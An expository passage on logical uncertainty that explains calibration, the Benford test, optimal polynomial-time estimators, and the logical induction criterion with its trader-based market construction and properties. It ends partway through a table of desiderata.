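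This limitation may mostly affect peculiar sentences. The universal claims that the proof forces below 51% are about the reasoner's own future probabilities and were constructed to produce the conflict. The theorem gives no reason to think that Goldbach's conjecture is among them, but it doesn't rule this out. If the conjecture is true but unprovable, a reasoner that is coherent in the limit and non-dogmatic could stay at 30% on it forever.

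## Calibration and accuracy

A reasoner's probabilities can be coherent even when its confidence is groundless. For example, it can assign 91% to the 10^100th digit of π being a 7 and 1% to each of the other nine digits, and the ten probabilities add up to 1.

Calibration is the traditional way to say exactly what is wrong with such numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Pascal. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. In mathematics, the frequency has to be measured over a list of different questions. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be sentences that the axioms can settle, and take the probabilities Pₙ(φₙ), as for approximate coherence. The reasoner is calibrated on the list if, for any range from a to b that contains infinitely many of these probabilities, the share of true sentences among those whose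 probabilities are in the range approaches a number between a and b.

A reasoner asked on day n whether the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7 will soon be unable to compute the answer in time. Mathematicians expect, but have not proved, that the answer is yes for a tenth of these questions. If they are right, a reasoner that always gives a probability of 10% is calibrated. But someone who knew the digits could reorder the infinite list of questions so that the answers alternate between yes and no. The answer would then be yes half the time, and the same 10% would be badly calibrated. Calibration therefore depends on the list of questions and its order, as well as on the reasoner.

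### Too weak on the whole list, too strong on every part

A reasoner can be calibrated and still miss simple patterns. Suppose the nth question is whether n is divisible by 10. A reasoner that always answers 10% is calibrated, even though the last digit of n settles every case. In each run of ten questions, it is off by 0.1 on nine and by 0.9 on one, so its mean squared error is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09, compared with 0 for a reasoner that sees the pattern.

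Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner has given 80% to a hundred claims and only 60 of them are true. It can then give 80% to a hundred claims it knows to be true, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Now 160 of the 200 claims are true, which is exactly 80%. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner can always improve its calibration by understating what it knows.

Both faults show up on a suitable part of the list. Among the multiples of 10, every claim of divisibility is true, but the reasoner still answers 10%. Requiring calibration on every infinite part of the list, however, would be too strict. For the digits of π, one such part consists of exactly those n for which the digit is a 7. Every sentence there is true, so the sensible answer of 10% fails. More generally, if a reasoner's probability stays below 90% on infinitely many true sentences, those sentences form a part of the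 list on which it is miscalibrated. The same is true if its probability stays above 10% on infinitely many false sentences. A reasoner could meet the requirement only if the probabilities it gave when each question was asked came ever closer to the truth as the list went on, which again amounts to logical omniscience.

Richard von Mises met the same difficulty in 1919 when he tried to define a random sequence as one whose frequencies stay the same on every part that a gambler might select. If the gambler can select any part at all, no interesting sequence qualifies. In 1940, Alonzo Church proposed counting only the selections that a program can make. For a reasoner with limited time, the program should also be fast. Assigning 10% to every claim that a number is divisible by 10 fails this test, because a fast program can pick out the multiples of 10. As far as anyone knows, no fast program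 can pick out the 7s among the late digits of π, so assigning 10% to each of those digits being a 7 passes. Logical inductors, the subject of the next section, satisfy a version of this requirement.

### When good probabilities look bad

Even a sensible reasoner can look miscalibrated if one unknown fact settles many questions. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list of statements in which the first statement, the next 10, the next 100 and so on form clusters. The statements in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some very late digit of π is even. The reasoner should give each statement a probability of 50%. But each cluster contains more than 90% of the statements listed so far, so the share that are true is above 90% at the end of a true cluster and below 10% at the end of a false one. This share keeps swinging forever, and the reasoner looks calibrated only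 when it passes 50%.

Average accuracy misleads in the same way. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) replaces the digits with fair coins, each of which determines the answers to a whole cluster of questions before anyone learns the result. Answering 50% always gives a squared error of 0.25. A gambler who always answers 100% heads has an error of 0 on heads and 1 on tails. After a cluster of heads, the gambler's average error is below 0.1, much lower than the sensible forecaster's 0.25. No forecaster can do as well as both this gambler and one who always answers tails. Giving later questions less weight can fix this example, but the problem returns if the clusters grow faster.

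The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on questions that each of them answered after learning the result of the previous question in the comparison. This counts each coin only once, so the gamblers lose. If some forecaster on EvOp's list gives the true probabilities on a subsequence of questions, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to those probabilities. EvOp learns slowly because it discards almost all the evidence, and the guarantees about how long convergence takes are extremely weak.

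### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test of whether a reasoner can find the right frequency without being told which questions belong together. The test uses the numbers 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on, where each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. The first is 3³ = 27. The second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. The nth sentence in the test states that the first digit of the nth number is a 1.

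All these numbers are powers of 3, whose first digits follow Benford's law. A power 3^k starts with a 1 when the fractional part of k × log₁₀3 is below log₁₀2, about 0.301. As k runs through the whole numbers, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of the powers start with a 1. The test uses only a very sparse selection of powers. Nobody has proved that the same share holds for them, but no better guess is available.

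To pass, a program must assign a probability to any sentence within a fixed time limit, and its probabilities for the test sentences must approach log₁₀2. A programmer could simply write that number into the program. The generalized test prevents this by covering every list that behaves like a biased coin, which Garrabrant and colleagues call an irreducible pattern. A fast program must be able to recognize the sentences on the list, and each sentence must be provable or refutable. The list has probability p if, for some constant c and every selection program W, the share of provable sentences among the first m that W selects in time differs from p by less than

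c × (length of W in bits) × √(log log m) / √m.

The results of a real biased coin would vary by about this much. For a million selected sentences, the last two factors come to about 0.0016, so a short program cannot pick out a part of the list where the frequency is noticeably different. The allowed difference is larger for longer programs because there are so many of them that some will fit the list by luck.

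The full list of claims about divisibility by 10 is not an irreducible pattern, because a short program can select the multiples. The claims about multiples form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the remaining claims form one with probability 0. A program that passes the generalized test must therefore assign probabilities that approach 1 for the multiples and 0 for the rest, so a program that always assigns 10% fails.

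### An algorithm that passes

The algorithm in the Benford paper tries many candidate probabilities for a sentence and looks for the one that best survives objections. Two kinds of short program take part, and both must accept the sentence in question. A program X marks out a class of similar sentences. A program Y marks out another class, and the algorithm uses the overlap to check whether the candidate probability is wrong. It goes through the earlier sentences in the overlap in order and stops at the first one it cannot settle in time. If it has settled Q of them and a share F are provable, the score of candidate P is the larger of

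- the length of X in bits;
- |F − P| × √Q / ((length of Y) × √(log log Q)).

For each Y, the algorithm chooses the X that gives the lowest score. It then rates P by the worst Y and outputs the P with the best rating.

Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and a program Z recognizes the pattern. If P is close to p, choosing X = Z keeps the score below a fixed constant for every Y, because no Y selects a part of the pattern with a very different frequency. If P stays a fixed distance from p, choosing Y = Z eventually makes the score high for every X. A short X that overlaps with the pattern has a frequency near p on the overlap, so |F − P| does not shrink to zero while √Q keeps growing. A long X gives a high score because of its length. In the limit, only candidates near p keep a low score.

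The algorithm decides which sentences count as similar by comparing candidate classes of sentences. A class is a good guide to a sentence if it is simple to describe and no simple program can pick out a part of it with a different frequency of true sentences. The result is purely asymptotic, though. The algorithm runs an enormous number of programs, and it needs more time than it allows the programs that pick out patterns.

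### Why rewarding overall success fails

A more obvious method comes from Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. It treats every program as a hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs and to those that fit the data. An adaptation for limited time draws random programs, keeps one that quickly gives the right answer to every question settled so far, and uses it for the next prediction. One would expect this to work, because a program that uses the right frequency for the Benford sentences will get more of them right than one that doesn't.

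Garrabrant (2015) gives an example of failure in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2ⁿ steps to compute and that, without that computation, looks random with a one-third chance of being 1. The predictor has about k² steps to answer question k.

1. For an even number k, the answer is f(k), so the right probability of a 1 is 1/3.
2. For an odd number 2k + 1, the answer is 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) is 1. The right probability is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
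3. By the time question 10^k comes up, a program has had time to compute f(2k + 1). It can also look up its own earlier answer to question 2k + 1.
4. If f(2k + 1) = 0, questions 2k + 1 and 10^k have the same answer. A program that copies its earlier guess will get both right or both wrong. If f(2k + 1) = 1, it can do the same by reversing its guess.

The earlier guess was 1 with probability 4/9, so the program now answers 1 with probability 4/9 if it copies that guess, or 5/9 if it reverses it. Both are wrong, since the right probability for question 10^k is still 1/3. But the method gives more weight to programs that copy or reverse the guess, because they are one and a half or three times as likely, depending on the bits involved, to get both questions right as programs that answer them separately. This advantage multiplies with every such pair, until the programs that give the right probabilities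 have almost no weight left.

An earlier post in the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series blames the failure on rewarding programs for getting the Benford sentences right *given that* they get everything else right. A sensible reasoner that learned f(2k + 1) would revise its opinion of question 2k + 1. The program has already committed to a guess, so it changes the later answer to match. The post does not formally prove that the method fails the Benford test itself, and the claim that every method of this general kind must fail is only a conjecture. The example is convincing enough, and it explains why the successful algorithm checks frequencies one class at a time.

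### Two halves of the problem in 2016

Matching frequencies is not enough either, because a reasoner should also be approximately coherent. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define a criterion for this part. Its conditions apply to lists of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out:

- the probability of a contradiction approaches 0;
- if each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges;
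- if the axioms prove, for every n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

Most of the results follow from the third condition. If every φₙ is a theorem and every ψₙ and χₙ is a contradiction, then Pₙ(φₙ) must approach 1, even if the shortest proof of φₙ grows too fast for anyone to find it by day n. If φₙ and ψₙ are mutually exclusive, taking χₙ to be "neither φₙ nor ψₙ" gives the approximate coherence discussed earlier. A list may also repeat one sentence forever, so an inductively coherent reasoner is coherent in the limit.

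The paper's algorithm modifies Demski's random theories by drawing programs instead of individual sentences. Each program prints a list of claims, and the algorithm keeps the whole list if it finds no contradiction with what it has already kept. A single short program can print infinitely many theorems. Once the algorithm has drawn enough programs, it will almost certainly have drawn that one, along with all the later theorems it prints. A procedure that draws sentences separately would have to draw each long theorem individually.

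Inductive coherence requires the probabilities of the ten possible values of a late digit of π to add up to about 1, but it does not require each to be about 10%. Giving one value 91% and the other nine 1% each would satisfy it. EvOp has the opposite limitation, since *Asymptotic Convergence* gives no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for "this program halts and outputs 1" and for its negation to add up to 1.

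MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented the two 2016 papers as solutions to separate halves of the problem, with the Benford paper as a limited early version of the frequency half. According to the announcement, the methods for one half did not appear to help with the other, and the two solutions looked hard to reconcile. The Benford paper had left open a similar question about whether a program could pass the generalized test and also converge to coherent probabilities on every sentence, including those the axioms leave undecided.

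The constructions suggest why this was difficult. Methods based on random theories have no obvious way to learn from past frequencies, which is also why Demski's prior failed Hahn's test with the 90% property. The frequency methods succeed by judging each class of questions separately, but this discards the links between sentences that coherence depends on. Selecting for success on all questions at once would restore those links, but it is also what made the Solomonoff-style method fail. Logical inductors, which the same group introduced later in 2016, combine coherence with learning from past frequencies.

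### Accuracy against bounded competitors

Squared error already separated the two reasoners on divisibility by 10. It belongs to a family of measures called proper scoring rules, under which a reasoner does best on average by reporting the probability it really holds. If a share q of some claims are true and the reasoner gives each of them probability p, its mean squared error, or Brier score, is

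q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The lowest value is at p = q. Plain distance from the truth doesn't have this property. If a tenth of the claims are true, the average distance is 0.1 + 0.8p, which is lowest when every answer is 0.

The first term on the right, (p − q)², measures miscalibration. The second measures how far the reasoner has failed to separate true claims from false ones. A reasoner that always answers 10% scores 0.09 on both divisibility and the late digits of π, and all of that error comes from the second term. This score is poor for divisibility but apparently the best attainable for the digits of π. Judging an accuracy score therefore requires comparing it with what other reasoners could achieve with similar resources.

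Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, builds a theory on this comparison. For each size k there is a probability distribution over questions x, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) shrinks towards zero at some specified rate. The small allowance is necessary because a competitor can always store the answers to finitely many questions.

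Accuracy in this sense implies calibration. Suppose a fast program S marks some questions with a 1 and the rest with a 0, and P's errors on the marked questions don't cancel out, so that E[(P − f)S] = c. Subtracting c from P's answers to the marked questions lowers the mean squared error by at least c². If P is optimal, c² can be at most ε, so c can be at most √ε. The correction needs a rough value of c for each size, which is one reason Kosoy often allows programs a short "advice" string that depends on the size but not on the question. With such advice allowed, an optimal estimator is calibrated on any subset of the questions that a fast program can mark, as long as the subset is not too rare. This is the restricted form of calibration needed for the digits of π.

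Some laws of probability also hold for optimal estimators. If two properties are mutually exclusive, adding suitable optimal estimators for each gives an optimal estimator for "one or the other". Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average, so two designers who each find one will usually get nearly the same probabilities.

It is harder to establish whether an optimal estimator exists. Kosoy proves that one exists for every problem if advice of logarithmic length is allowed and "shrinks" is suitably defined. The proof largely avoids the difficulty, since the advice is the best short program for each size, and there may be no way to compute it. A more useful theorem covers problems where a fast program can generate questions together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every program up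 to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error. It needs advice only if the generator does.

Cryptography provides examples of such problems. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who picks a random input and computes the output can ask a yes-or-no question about the input and already know the answer. For suitable questions, anyone who sees only the output can do no better than chance in polynomial time, so always assigning probability 1/2 is optimal. This depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that one-way functions exist.

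Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose each size k has only one question, such as whether the 10^k-th digit of π is a 7. "Always yes" and "always no" are both fast programs, and at every size one of them has an error of 0. An optimal estimator must match whichever is right, up to the small allowance, so it must be nearly right at every size. If no fast program can do that, no estimator is optimal. The sensible answer of 10% has a larger error than "always no" whenever the digit is not a 7. It can be optimal only if each size contains many digits, so that lucky guesses average out.

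### Who chooses the questions?

One fair criticism of calibration and average accuracy is that both depend on choices that have nothing to do with the reasoner, such as which questions it is asked. Kosoy's opening example shows how much these choices can matter. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers that size are prime, and a quick check shows that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this one, which raises the probability that it is prime to more than 20%. The bet breaks even at 9%, so it is worth taking, although it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099. This reasoning relies on Kosoy's stipulation that the friend is bad at mental arithmetic and has probably never seen the car before. A friend who had factored the number beforehand could offer the same bet only on composite plates and win every time, without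 changing the estimate's accuracy on random plates.

In Kosoy's theory, an estimator that is optimal for one distribution of questions stays optimal if a fast program reweights them, but the allowance for error grows as the favoured questions become rarer in the original distribution. For example, concentrating on 1% of the original questions multiplies the allowance by 100. The guarantee covers a user who is only interested in odd numbers, but not an opponent with more computing power, who can ask only whether certain digits of π are 7s when she already knows that they are. A reasoner that gives each digit a 10% probability of being a 7 then has a squared error of 0.81 on every question. The guarantee also doesn't cover questions that are so rare under the original distribution that errors on them hardly affect the average.

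However, a reasoner has to be judged on a class of questions, because a standard that looks at one question alone rewards lucky guesses. Answering 10% can therefore be right only as a policy for many questions. Requiring good performance on every list of questions that a fast program can write out at least prevents evaluators from picking a list on which the reasoner happens to do well. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a single claim, such as "prg(32) = 17", belongs to many lists. One list varies the program's input, another varies its output, and a third contains claims that prg(n) is greater than n. Doing well on all of these lists makes a silly answer about prg(32) less likely but can't rule it out, because one wrong answer doesn't change a reasoner's long-run record on any list.

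## Inexploitable beliefs and the logical induction criterion

The classical Dutch book test is too strict for a reasoner with limited time because, as in Eells's example, a bookmaker can profit from a digit of π that the reasoner has not computed. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the test by restricting the bettors to programs that run in polynomial time. A program wins only if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such program can beat it.

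These changes solve the problem of the digit of π. A programmer could write the 87,653rd digit, or the first million digits, into a betting program, and the program would make 90 cents on every ten-cent ticket it bought. But the program can store only finitely many digits, and it stops winning on each one once the reasoner has worked it out too. To win forever, the program would have to keep predicting later digits quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

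### Markets, proofs and plausible worlds

A market is a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each Pₙ assigns every sentence a fraction between 0 and 1. As in the Dutch book argument, the reasoner's probability for φ is also the price in dollars at which it will buy or sell a share of φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column each day. The entries record what the reasoner already believes, as distinct from what it could work out. Most people, for example, know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count before saying whether a sum of several dozen ones is.

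The reasoner also has access to a deductive process, a computable procedure that reveals more theorems each day. By day n it has revealed a finite set of sentences Dₙ, and it never withdraws any. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. One can also think of the process as a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner should assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before their proofs arrive.

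The last ingredient is a way to value shares in unsettled sentences. A world marks every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it marks everything in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can still be absurd in other ways. Early on, for example, the 87,653rd digit of π may be both a 7 and a 3 in some plausible world, because the process has not yet produced the theorem that a digit has only one value. As the process produces more theorems, it rules out more worlds, until only those consistent with the axioms remain.

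### Traders and exploitation

A trader's strategy for each day lists how many shares of various sentences to buy or sell at that day's prices. These amounts can depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so the program has more time on later days. Garrabrant and colleagues are not committed to polynomial time. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would produce less capable inductors that need less computing power.

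The orders must also change continuously as the prices change. Suppose a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. This trader places an order at every price. If its order instead shrinks smoothly to zero as the price nears 50 cents, it stops trading there. The algorithm described below depends on this continuity, as does the later section's treatment of sentences about the market's own prices.

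To find a trader's net worth in a given world, add up the cash it has received, subtract the cash it has paid, and count each share it holds as $1 or nothing according to that world. Shares it has sold count against it in the same way. A trader exploits the market if

- for some fixed amount b, its net worth never falls below −b in any world that is plausible at the time; and
- no fixed amount limits how high its net worth rises in such worlds.

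A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic is a market that satisfies this criterion relative to a deductive process that, in the limit, rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with Peano arithmetic.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The process proves the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which it loses in any world where the sentence is false. After day 10 no such world is plausible, and every share is worth 50 cents more than it cost. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead in every plausible world and has never risked more than $4.50, so it exploits the market.

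Now suppose the trader buys one share a day, at the same price, in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. By day 1,000, it is $500 ahead in some plausible worlds and $500 behind in others. The possible gain and the possible loss both keep growing, so the trader is only gambling, and the criterion allows the price.

A trader can make a safe profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the process outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

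### One trade in detail

The simplest way to exploit a market is to find two prices that ought to be equal. Let φ be any sentence, and suppose that on some day it costs $0.40 while its double negation, "not not φ", costs $0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys the cheaper sentence and sells the dearer one, in amounts equal to the difference in price. Here the difference is 0.10, so the trader

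- buys 0.1 of a share of φ for $0.04;
- sells 0.1 of a share of "not not φ" for $0.05.

φ and "not not φ" have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the shares the trader owns and the shares it owes cancel exactly, leaving it with a profit of one cent whether or not φ is true. The trader doesn't need to know anything about φ to make this profit. If the gap lasts for 1,000 days, the trader gains $10. It never risks any money, so it exploits any market that keeps the gap open forever.

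On a day when the gap is δ, the trader gains δ². Its total gain is the sum of the squared gaps, which must be finite in a logical inductor. The gap must therefore shrink to zero fast enough for that sum to be finite. A gap of 1/√n on day n shrinks too slowly, because its squares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the gap on day n is 1/n, this trader never makes more than $1.65, but another trader that places orders n times as large on day n gains 1/n that day, so its total profit grows without limit.

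### Building a market that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some program meets the criterion, even though infinitely many traders can bet against its mistakes. Their algorithm computes how the traders will react to every possible set of prices and then chooses prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

Start with a single trader. Take any prices and look at what the trader would do. If it would buy a sentence, raise that price by the number of shares it wants, and if it would sell, lower the price by the number it offers, without going above 1 or below 0. For one sentence with price p and order T(p), the new price is

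max(0, min(1, p + T(p))).

Suppose the trader buys 0.7 − p shares at price p, where a negative number means a sale. At a price of 0.4 it buys 0.3 shares, so the price moves to 0.7, where the trader buys nothing. A trader that always buys one share pushes the price up to 1, where it pays a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar.

With many sentences, changing one price can alter the trader's orders for all the others, so repeated adjustment might never settle. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. It says that a continuous rule that moves the points of a cube around inside it, in any number of dimensions, must leave at least one point where it was. The possible prices for k sentences form a k-dimensional cube, and the adjustment is continuous because the trader's orders are. At prices that the adjustment does not change, the trader buys only sentences that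 cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. A program may be unable to write these prices exactly as fractions, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. The trader's total gain by any day is therefore less than $1.

The algorithm next limits each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars, so that a reckless trader cannot wipe out a clever one's gains when the algorithm combines them. If a trader has already lost its whole budget in some plausible world, it makes no more trades. Otherwise, the algorithm shrinks any order that could take the trader over budget. Suppose a trader with a budget of $3 has lost $2 in some plausible world and places an order that could lose another $4 there. Only $1 remains, so the algorithm shrinks the order to a quarter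 of its size. A trader that would have stayed within its budget trades exactly as before.

The algorithm then pools all the traders into one. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, runs each program only for as long as its limit allows, and ignores any program that doesn't produce a valid strategy in time. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list. The kth trader joins the pool on day k, in copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). A copy can lose at most b dollars before this scaling, so the pool as a whole can lose at most

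the sum over all k and b of b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars.

If some trader exploits the market, so does its copy with a large enough budget. The pool receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains, minus at most $2 for everyone else's losses. Even a tiny fraction of an unlimited gain is unlimited, so the pool exploits the market as well.

On day n, the algorithm writes out the pool's strategy and finds prices at which the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The pool therefore gains less than $1 in total and does not exploit the market, so no efficiently computable trader exploits it either.

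The pool gives less weight to later traders on the list, much as Solomonoff induction gives less weight to longer programs, and Garrabrant and colleagues regard their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style method. But a trader doesn't have to answer every question, unlike the programs in the predictor that failed earlier. A trader that knows something about multiples of 10 can trade only in claims about them. A trader also gains nothing by making its answers agree with its earlier guesses, because each share pays according to whether one sentence is true. A trader that bought at 4/9 when only a third of the sentences were true would lose money.

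The search through possible prices is brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theorems below apply to every market that meets the criterion, however its prices are computed.

### Learning what the axioms prove

They all rest on the idea that if a fast program can detect a pattern the prices don't reflect, a fast trader can profit from it. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore come to reflect every such pattern.

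This explains why a price has to settle down. If the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. The limiting prices are also coherent, because any lasting violation of the laws of probability would allow a safe trade like the one with the double negation.

Timely learning is more surprising. Suppose the program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is short, and one can prove it by running prg on n, but the run might take 2ⁿ days. One would expect a reasoner to remain unsure of φₙ until about then. But if a fast program can write out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then in any logical inductor

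Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows,

no matter how long the proofs take. The idea of the proof is as follows.

1. Suppose that Pₙ(φₙ) is below 0.9 on infinitely many days.
2. A trader waits for one of these days and buys one share of φₙ for less than 90 cents.
3. It then holds the share until the deductive process proves φₙ, even if that takes 2ⁿ days, and ignores every other opportunity in the meantime.
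4. The share is now worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least ten cents. It returns to step 2.
5. The trader never has more than 90 cents at risk, but it makes this gain infinitely often. It therefore exploits the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor.

The same argument works for any threshold below 1. The full proof replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one to keep the trader's orders continuous. The argument works only because the trader can wait arbitrarily long, so the theorem gives no bound on how long the prices will take to become good.

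Garrabrant and colleagues compare the situation to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced striking formulas with little or no proof. After checking enough of them, Hardy had reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

The choice to test the nth sentence on day n hardly matters. If a fast program can write out the whole list, a fast program can also write out only the even-numbered sentences or only the odd-numbered ones. Applying the theorem to each half shows that the reasoner eventually learns at least two sentences a day. The same argument works for n² sentences by day n, or any other polynomial number.

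A logical inductor also learns how sentences constrain each other. Suppose each line of a list contains several sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence on each line is true. Then the day-n probabilities of the sentences on line n add up to nearly 1 when n is large. The reasoner with two warehouses, which hired both crews every day, therefore fails the criterion. A logical inductor learns other linear relations in the same way. For example, if the axioms prove that exactly three of the seven sentences on each line are true, the seven probabilities come to add up to about 3, even if the reasoner has no idea which three are true. Inductive coherence follows from these results.

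### Calibration and frequencies

The criterion yields a version of calibration on the parts of a list that a fast program can pick out. Take a list of sentences that the axioms can settle, and let a fast program give each sentence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the market's prices. The weights must add up to infinity. Weights of 0 and 1 simply select part of the list. The average bias over the first n sentences is

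[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where tᵢ is 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. In a logical inductor, the average bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. Selecting the sentences whose probabilities are near 80% gives calibration as a special case. If the share of true sentences among them converges, it converges to about 80%.

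The convergence condition matters because even a sensible reasoner can look badly biased for long stretches on the clusters described earlier. A trader can't exploit this apparent bias, because it would have to buy or sell a whole cluster of shares before learning how any of them turned out. Since the clusters keep growing, its possible losses would have no limit.

The bias does converge to 0 if the selected sentences are far enough apart that a program has time to settle each one before the reasoner has to give a probability for the next. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a selection "allows good feedback". A trader betting on these sentences can collect on each bet before making the next, so it never has much at risk.

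To conclude that a late digit of π has a 10% probability of being a 7, we also need the digits to look random to the reasoner. A list of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every selection of the kind just described, the share of true sentences converges to p. In a logical inductor, Pₙ(φₙ) then approaches p. Suppose φₙ is the sentence that a particular digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows too fast with n for anyone to compute the digit in time. If no fast selection can pick out the 7s, the reasoner's probability on day n will be close to 10%. It moves to 0 or 1 later, when the process reveals the digit.

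A stronger version of the theorem covers the clusters. It considers only selections that, for some suitable length of wait, put limited weight on the sentences in any waiting period. This is the idea behind EvOp, and it leads to the sensible answer of 50%.

### Staying open-minded

Logical inductors are non-dogmatic, and a simple trader enforces this. Suppose the axioms do not refute φ, but its price falls towards zero. A trader with $1 spends 50 cents on one share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Since φ remains true in some plausible world, the possible value of those shares also grows without limit. A logical inductor cannot be exploited this way, so the price must stay above some positive number. The same argument with selling instead of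 buying shows that the probability of a sentence without a proof cannot approach 1.

Logical inductors are also uniformly non-dogmatic, so they give positive probability to whole theories with infinitely many axioms. A numerical bound holds too. There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every sentence φ that the axioms do not refute, the limiting probability is at least

C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. This resembles Hahn's numerical floor, except that a long sentence with a simple pattern counts as short.

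The same open-mindedness allows a logical inductor to learn from observation. Its language can be extended with symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, …, each standing for an observation about which the axioms imply nothing. The inductor's limiting probability for any sequence of observations is then at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. That predictor, known as the universal semimeasure, does about as well as any computable one, but no program can compute it exactly.

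One can also condition a logical inductor on a new axiom ψ by dividing Pₙ(φ and ψ) by Pₙ(ψ). On early days, the inductor may not yet have learned how "and" works for these sentences. If it assigns 0.12 to "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 to ψ, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the result at 1 and prove that the capped probabilities form a logical inductor over the enlarged theory.

By the theorem of Sawin and Demski, a logical inductor cannot be Gaifman inductive, and it never becomes certain of Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture is true but unprovable. Timely learning makes this less serious. Let φₙ state that the conjecture holds for every even number from 4 up to 10^(10ⁿ). If the conjecture is true, each φₙ is a theorem, because a long enough calculation would prove it. A fast program can list these sentences, so Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. The reasoner comes to expect no exception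 within any range a computable function can describe, while allowing that one might exist beyond all such ranges.

If no program on a list halts, the reasoner learns to give almost no probability to the nth program halting within f(n) steps, for any computable function f. It may never become certain that a given program runs forever.

### The seventeen desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen desiderata and designed their algorithm to meet two of them, computability and approximate inexploitability. They found that ten of the others followed from these two.

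| | Desideratum | What a good reasoner should do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | Use a method that a program can carry out | Met |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | Approach fully coherent beliefs | Met |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Respect logical relations before settling the sentences | Met |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Fall back on the frequency among similar claims | Met |
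| 5 | Calibration | Be right about 80% of the time when 80% confident | Met, if the frequencies converge |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | Avoid certainty without proof | Met in the limit |
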